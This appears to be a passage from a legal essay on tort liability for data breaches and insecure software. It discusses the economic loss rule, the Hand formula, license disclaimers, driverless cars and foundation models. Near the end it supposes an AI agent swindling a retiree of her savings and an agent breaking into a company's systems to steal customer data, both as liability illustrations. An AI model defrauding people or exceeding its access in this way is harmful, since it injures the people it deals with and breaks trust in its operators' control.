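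The First Circuit later accepted part of Rustad and Koenig's argument in a case about hackers who had broken into a grocery chain's database. According to Justia's *In re Hannaford Bros.* (2011), the court revived the shoppers' negligence claim because Maine law allowed them to recover the cost of limiting the damage. Inside Privacy's *First Circuit Holds That Mitigation Costs Are Sufficient to Support Claims* lists these costs as replacing cards and buying credit insurance. Thieves had already used some of the stolen card numbers, so the shoppers had better reason to protect themselves than the customers in *Guin*.

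### The economic loss rule

Even if a customer has receipts for her losses, the rule that barred the banks' claims may bar hers too. Courts usually trace its modern form to *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Faulty turbines on four supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued in tort for repairs and lost profits because it was too late to sue in contract. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the parties could have dealt with such losses when they made their bargain, and warranty law already protected what they had paid for. Lower courts then extended the rule well beyond defective products.

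Rustad and Koenig reply that the reasoning does not fit data theft, because a customer usually has no useful contract remedy. Her contract may disclaim liability for poor security, and she may have no contract at all with the firm that lost her data. They also cite two cases about airports. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant recover for business it lost because a contractor finished renovations late. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline recover after a railroad's chemical fire closed its terminal and stopped its flights. In both cases the defendant could foresee specifically who would suffer. A data handler can identify the potential victims even more precisely, because it has a list of their names.

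Rustad and Koenig admit that few courts had followed those two decisions. *TJX* also undercuts their expectation that the economic loss rule would apply mainly where the parties had a contract with each other, because the banks had no contract with TJX and lost anyway. Boudin justified the rule differently, as a limit on otherwise open-ended liability to anyone affected by a careless act. Even if a list of names makes the claimants predictable, there might be 45 million of them, so his concern about the extent of liability remains.

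In *Cybersecurity, Identity Theft, and the Limits of Tort Liability*, the law professor Vincent Johnson (2005) examines the economic loss rule more carefully by considering its purposes. The rule keeps liability from spreading without limit, excludes speculative losses, and stops people from using tort law to escape bad bargains. None of these purposes justifies denying a victim her out-of-pocket costs, which estimates at the time put at $800 to $1,400. The company could have limited its liability by deleting her details, she can add up her losses from receipts, and nobody expects her to negotiate security terms with every firm that has a file on her.

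Johnson would still generally leave other losses uncompensated. By one estimate, victims spent an average of 600 hours restoring their credit. Paying them for that time at their usual hourly rates would give a lawyer far more than an unemployed homemaker. Lost chances to buy a house or get a car loan are even harder to value. Johnson would also rarely allow damages for distress, and normally not if nobody had accessed the claimant's data.

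### A cap on damages or a broader injury

Johnson proposes replacing the uncertainty with a cap on liability for companies that tell people about a data breach. Such a company would owe those people only the cost of monitoring their security and taking reasonable steps against identity theft. A company that kept quiet or had been reckless would get no cap. Victims would receive a modest sum without waiting for fraud to happen, and companies would have a reason to look for intrusions and report them.

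The cap could still be expensive for companies. At the $390 retail price in the TJX settlement, monitoring for 451,000 people would cost about $176 million. But the cap could also fall short of the real harm, because a person who was warned and later lost $5,000 to fraud would bear that loss herself. The company would then pay for only part of L in the Hand formula. Johnson thinks bad publicity, regulators and companies' own fraud losses would keep pressing them to invest in security, but Rustad and Koenig start from the premise that such pressures are too weak.

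Kesan and Hayes, in *Liability for Data Injuries* (2019), would instead broaden what counts as harm. Rustad and Koenig's 2005 article had warned that rampant cybercrime would turn the internet into a lawless Wild West where business was difficult. Kesan and Hayes write that this forecast "misses some marks", given the healthy state of online commerce in 2018. They think it was right about the loss of trust between consumers and the companies that hold their data, and they think this distrust has fueled lawsuits.

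Kesan and Hayes want courts to recognize a duty to secure data, partly because both companies and individuals systematically underestimate the risk. This gives the duty a basis that the 2007 article lacks. Even a company that honestly compares B with P × L will spend too little if it underestimates P, and the prospect of liability may make it check its estimate. They also argue that courts focus too much on economic harm. In their view, insecure data harms a person's privacy and autonomy whether or not she loses money. If courts agreed, the injury would exist as soon as the data got out and would not be purely financial, which would remove both of the usual barriers to compensation. Courts would then have to put a price on privacy, making L even harder to estimate.

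### Rulings since 2018

The largest change in the law on duty came from Pennsylvania. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical center and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court held that the employer owed its staff a duty of care because it had required them to provide the information and then stored it on computers connected to the internet, allegedly without adequate protection. It also held that the economic loss rule did not apply, because this duty existed independently of any contract. Rustad and Koenig had asked for both results. Massachusetts law would probably still have barred the claim on the same facts.

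The injury barrier has been harder to overcome, and the US Supreme Court has reinforced it in federal court. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of future harm does not by itself give a person standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. Standing is separate from the present-injury requirement in negligence, but many of the same people fail both tests, and a lack of standing ends their claims earlier in the case.

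Victims of a data breach can sometimes sue without proof of fraud if their stolen data has been published, but mere exposure is often not enough. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), a federal appeals court in Virginia let customers sue if their stolen driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web, where criminals trade such data, but not if they had shown only that a hacker took the numbers. In *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a suit by a clinic's patient who relied on an increased risk of identity theft. Someone had used her phone number and city in a loan application under another name, but anyone could have found those details without the breach.

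None of these decisions compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The intermediate court in *Dittman* came closest when it refused to recognize a duty, partly because security could cost employers a lot and could never stop every data breach. The court considered the burden of security but not its benefit, and a precaution can be worth its cost even if it doesn't stop every breach. The supreme court reversed the decision without comparing costs and benefits itself. It relied on an older principle, that anyone whose conduct creates a risk must take reasonable care, and left the question of how much security was reasonable for later in the case.

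## Applying the test to developers of software and AI

A careful data handler can still lose data because of a flaw in software that it bought and could not inspect. Rustad and Koenig had addressed that problem earlier, in their 2005 article, which proposed a tort that would make developers liable when criminals exploited a known vulnerability in their products. According to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, they wanted a statute to create the tort, because contract law gave users no meaningful remedy and existing tort claims were hard to win. Their 2007 proposal for data handlers relies on judges instead.

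The limit to known vulnerabilities matters under the Hand formula because searching for a flaw may cost far more than repairing it. A developer that already knows about a flaw only has to repair it and distribute the repair, but one that doesn't must also pay for the search.

Rustad and Koenig also considered contributory negligence, comparative negligence and assumption of risk as possible defenses for a developer. If a developer releases a repair in January and a company that hasn't installed it is attacked in June, the old rule of contributory negligence would bar the company's claim because of its own carelessness. Under comparative negligence, if a jury put 60% of the blame on the company, the developer would pay 40% of the loss, much as Hand made the owner of the Anna C bear part of the loss from the sinking. Assumption of risk would apply if the company had knowingly accepted the danger.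 None of these defenses applies to claims by the people whose records the company held, since they had no say in when it installed repairs.

### Disclaimers in software licenses

A developer seldom has to defend the care it took, because its license usually excludes liability. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, explains that developers exclude it through the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly every American state has adopted. The code lets a seller disclaim warranties and limit the buyer's remedies. Courts have also generally held that it displaces tort claims for property damage, at least between businesses.

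Scott considers the result lopsided. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives of public companies vouch for their financial controls, which run on software. A false certification can bring a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. If the executives ask the software's developer for a similar assurance, the developer declines on the grounds that all software has bugs.

Rustad and Koenig would void such clauses for data security but not for skydiving. They cite a Wisconsin case, *Richards v. Richards* (1994), for the principle that courts should not enforce a waiver if the signer had no chance to bargain.

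That reasoning applies to some software licenses better than others. Someone who needs an operating system for work has little choice about the license terms. But Scott notes that General Electric negotiated a contract that held its software supplier accountable for quality, and a court has less reason to rewrite a deal between two large companies. Playing a video game is optional, like parachute jumping, but a player who accepts the risk that the game will crash hasn't obviously accepted the risk that a thief will use it to empty a bank account.

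Striking out the disclaimer may not be enough. In *Rebooting Cybertorts For The Internet of Things*, an opinion piece in the Harvard Law Record, Rustad and Koenig admit they were wrong to predict in 2002 that new torts would soon protect consumers online. They blame contract terms that send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides the state doctrine that judges had used to strike down some of these terms. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced a ban on class arbitration even if arbitrating alone would cost more than the claimant could recover. A user who lost $60 would have no sensible way to claim it, however careless the developer had been. State judges who agreed with Rustad and Koenig could do little about this, which helps explain why the two now look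 to Congress.

But a license binds only the people who accept it, and a patient whose hospital keeps records in a flawed database has no agreement with the database's developer. In *In re Accellion* (2024), a federal court in California let people in roughly this position pursue a negligence claim against the developer of file-transfer software that organizations had used to handle the plaintiffs' data. The patient would still have to overcome the economic loss rule, which Scott expects to bar most claims over stolen data. A developer can also argue that the thief's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the loss.

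### Which flaws a developer should have repaired

A data handler protects its own computers, while a developer's mistake can expose everyone who uses the product, so L is much larger for the developer. A repair also costs little per user, because the developer has to write it only once. If most computers run the same operating system, one vulnerability can expose them all. Chong (2013), in *Bad Code*, compares this danger to the Irish potato famine, when one disease destroyed genetically identical plants across the country.

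Chong reports that users install updates late or not at all, which reduces the loss a repair prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw carries an expected loss of $1 on each of a million computers, and a repair costs $500,000. If only 40% of users install it, the repair prevents $400,000 of loss and isn't worth writing. If the developer spends another $100,000 on automatic installation and the repair reaches 90% of the computers, it prevents $900,000 of loss at a total cost of $600,000. A court should therefore weigh the two steps together, because it would find no negligence if it considered the repair alone. The example also weakens the case for blaming careless users, a habit Rustad and Koenig criticized in the industry, because developers who know that users neglect updates can plan for it.

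A repair can also do damage. In 2013, a Microsoft security update clashed with other companies' programs and stopped some customers' computers from starting, and Microsoft had to tell customers how to remove it. The burden of a repair therefore includes the time to test it and the chance that it goes wrong, as it did for the Sedona Conference's mortgage startup.

Chong argues that software could be much safer without being perfect, in reply to the usual objection to developer liability that nobody can write complex software without flaws. Chong accepts that perfect security was out of reach, and cites an estimate of 20 to 30 bugs per thousand lines of commercial code. At that rate, Windows XP, with at least 40 million lines, would have had 800,000 bugs or more, though most bugs give an attacker no way in. The security company Qualys found that 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of exposure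 to attack. One of the most common and serious vulnerabilities, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold, was entirely preventable.

The Hand formula can account for some vulnerabilities causing much more loss than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities with a total expected loss of $5 million, and each costs $10,000 to repair. If the worst 100 account for 90% of the loss, repairing them costs $1 million and prevents $4.5 million in expected losses. Repairing the other 900 costs $9 million and prevents only $500,000. A developer would therefore be negligent if it left the worst 100 unrepaired, but could reasonably leave the rest.

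This assumes that the developer knew where the flaws were. After an attack, a claimant can show that a single mistake would have cost $10,000 to correct, which makes almost any developer look careless. If the developer didn't know about the flaw, a fairer test counts the cost of the search that would have found it and the benefit of finding all the other flaws that search would have turned up. Suppose a review that finds the worst hundred flaws costs $2 million. Repairs bring the total to $3 million, less than the $4.5 million at stake, so the developer should have paid for the review. If the review costs $4 million, the total is $5 million and the developer need not do it.

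Chong distinguishes localized coding errors, which automated tools may detect, from mistakes in a program's basic design, which are harder to find and to repair. But Scott cites a study by Andrew Jaquith that attributed 70% of security weaknesses to design flaws that developers could have anticipated had they paid more attention to security. The cheapest precaution against such flaws may be an extra month of planning before anyone writes the code.

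The legal scholar Jim Dempsey proposes holding developers liable for software flaws that are easy to find and treating those that are hard to find differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier summarizes the proposal in *On Software Liabilities* (2024). A public list of common software weaknesses, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains under a government contract, would help set a legal minimum. Above that minimum, a safe harbor would limit a developer's liability.

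Under Dempsey's minimum, courts would not have to estimate P and L for familiar mistakes. The result would usually match the Hand formula's, since a well-known flaw is cheap to look for and attackers know about it too. The two could differ when a listed weakness is in a part of the program that no attacker can reach. Still, a fixed list is more predictable than a jury, and a small developer can check its code against the list without an economic analysis.

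For flaws above the minimum, courts would still need evidence about which precautions work. An essay on the legal site Just Security warns that without such evidence, companies will introduce their own and argue for whatever standard suits them.

### Objections to a negligence rule for developers

Warner and Sloan, in *Vulnerable Software*, agree that software has too many vulnerabilities and that developers leave them in to save money and reach the market first. But they call liability for negligent design "unworkable" and would rely instead on social norms about product risk. One advantage of norms is that nobody has to prove a case in court. They seem less promising where customers can't tell secure software from insecure software, and so can't easily punish developers for the vulnerabilities.

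Roger Grimes, a computer security specialist, objected that if all software has security bugs, every developer, even a one-person shop, would face lawsuits. Chong replied in The New Republic that no sensible proposal covers every vulnerability. The Hand formula supports this reply, because a developer that has taken the worthwhile precautions is not negligent under it. But a one-person shop still has to pay a lawyer to show that it took them, and neither B nor P × L includes that cost.

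Most proposals would make developers liable for vulnerabilities that hackers exploit but not for other flaws. In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Micah Musser (2025) thinks this focus is mistaken, partly because it would distort developers' incentives. A faulty update that shuts down a hospital's computers may cost the hospital as much as an attack would. Suppose a developer could spend $100,000 to prevent either $120,000 of losses from hackers or $300,000 of losses from crashes. If it is liable only for hacking, it will spend the money on preventing the smaller loss.

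This is a serious problem for the 2005 tort, which covers only flaws that enable crime. The Hand formula has no such limit, and testing often catches other flaws too. If the duty covered only security, a court would count only part of the benefit of testing and might excuse a developer for skipping tests that were well worth their cost.

If developers had to answer for every kind of flaw, their liability could be enormous. Musser would therefore limit who can sue, using malpractice law as the model. Lawyers generally owe a duty of competent work to their clients, not to everyone their work affects. If courts applied a similar limit strictly to developers, the hospital's patients couldn't sue the developer. They would have to sue the hospital, which could then try to recover from the developer. But the patients could win only if the hospital was itself careless or owed them something under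 a contract. If the hospital took every reasonable precaution and the developer did not, the patients would bear the loss.

American courts have mostly refused to treat programming as a profession. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal judge in New Jersey said that a profession has licensing, a code of ethics and a system of discipline, and puts social responsibility above profit. Scott thinks the early rulings came from a time when software firms were small and programming had few standard methods or courses. By 2008 many developers of security software were certified in their field, and Scott would hold them to a higher standard than developers of word processors or games.

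Judges disagreed even in the early years. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana appeals court compared a company that had commissioned an accounting program to a client seeking a lawyer's advice, rather than to a customer buying "seed corn, soap, or cam shafts". The comparison suits software written for one client better than it suits a program written by hundreds of people, only some of them certified, and used by millions of strangers.

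Strict liability would avoid the argument about professional standards, and Hurwitz prefers it for data breaches. Developers object that a user knows better than they do what it would lose if a system failed, and can insure against that loss. This is a fair point about a factory that depends on one program, but not about the people whose details the factory stores. Scott found no reported American decision up to 2008 that held a developer strictly liable for defective software.

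Buyers and regulators can also press developers to improve security without a lawsuit. Scott estimates that the federal government accounted for about 42% of the market for security software in 2004, a large enough share to demand warranties. Because maintaining separate versions of a program is expensive, other customers would probably get the more secure one. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission pursued Microsoft for inaccurate statements about the security of its Passport login service, rather than for the security itself. The press reported possible fines of up to $2.2 trillion. Microsoft reportedly spent $100 million on a security program, although Scott's evidence doesn't show how much of that it would have spent anyway.

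### Driverless cars

A pedestrian whose leg is broken because of defective software in a driverless car avoids two obstacles that victims of data theft face, since the injury has already happened and the loss is not purely financial. In *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, Rustad (2023) proposes that developers who supply software for these cars be strictly liable for deaths and injuries that "dangerously defective code" causes. Developers could not use their licenses to disclaim warranties or cap damages, and manufacturers, distributors and retailers would also be accountable.

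Rustad starts from a federal study that identified driver error as the critical reason for 94% of crashes. When software drives, the mistakes that remain will more often be the developer's, and a passenger who never touches the controls can hardly be at fault. Rustad also warns that criminals could hack a car and speed it up or put it into reverse, so the proposal overlaps with the older concern about software that enables crime.

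This goes further than the 2005 and 2007 articles, which rested on negligence, because an injured pedestrian would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. A court would still have to decide whether the code was defective, and a crash alone doesn't prove that, since even a car with good software will sometimes hit a person who runs into the road. For the design of ordinary products, many American courts ask whether a safer alternative was available at reasonable cost. If they asked the same about driving software, they would still be applying much of the Hand formula, though they would call the liability strict. But the developer could not rely on disclaimers or avoid liability by showing that its engineers had worked carefully.

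Rustad and Koenig argued in the Harvard Law Record that the threat of damages would make carmakers test a car's security before selling it and keep repairing known vulnerabilities for as long as it is in use. The cost of a precaution can change over that time, and a carmaker that can send a repair over the internet has a much smaller burden than one that must recall every car to a garage.

### Foundation models

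Foundation models are large AI models that companies adapt to many tasks, such as writing code or answering customers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan compares negligence with other forms of liability for these models and favors developing negligence law step by step. One step would be for courts to widen the duty of care so that people could recover for economic or emotional injury if a model had behaved in a way "closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing".

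Suppose an AI agent tricks a retired teacher out of her savings. A human swindler would be liable for fraud, but she cannot sue the agent, and its developer may owe her no duty in negligence because her loss is purely financial. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, she could recover if the developer had been careless. The proposal limits the number of claims by requiring serious wrongdoing, which would presumably exclude a claim over a model's error in a tax return. The case would be stronger if an agent broke into a company's computers and stole its customers' details, because the developer's own product would have carried out the theft, whereas Rustad and Koenig needed a theory that made a company answer for a criminal's act.

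A court that recognizes a wider duty must still decide how much care to require. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for software developers, and warns that tort liability could halt innovation in the field. The Hand formula supplies a standard in principle. For a foundation model, the precautions to weigh might include more testing before release, closer monitoring afterwards, or keeping the model away from certain tasks. P is harder to estimate than for a stolen laptop, because the same model may do thousands of different jobs and a new model has little record of accidents.

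AI could also change how much care ordinary software developers owe. Rustad and Koenig wrote in 2007 that the cheaper a precaution is, the more likely a failure to take it is negligent. They were writing about encryption and staff training, but the same reasoning should apply to AI that checks code for flaws. In the earlier example, a $4 million review was not worth its cost. If AI reduced the price to $400,000, the review and repairs together would cost $1.4 million and prevent $4.5 million of losses, and a developer that skipped them would be negligent. Attackers could search the same program just as cheaply. That would raise P and require developers to do more checking.

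Cheaper searching would lower only part of the burden, because engineers would still have to sort real flaws from false alarms, write the repairs, and make sure that the repairs did not break anything else. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer could not excuse its failure to use the new tools by showing that few of its competitors used them, if the tools were available and worth their price.
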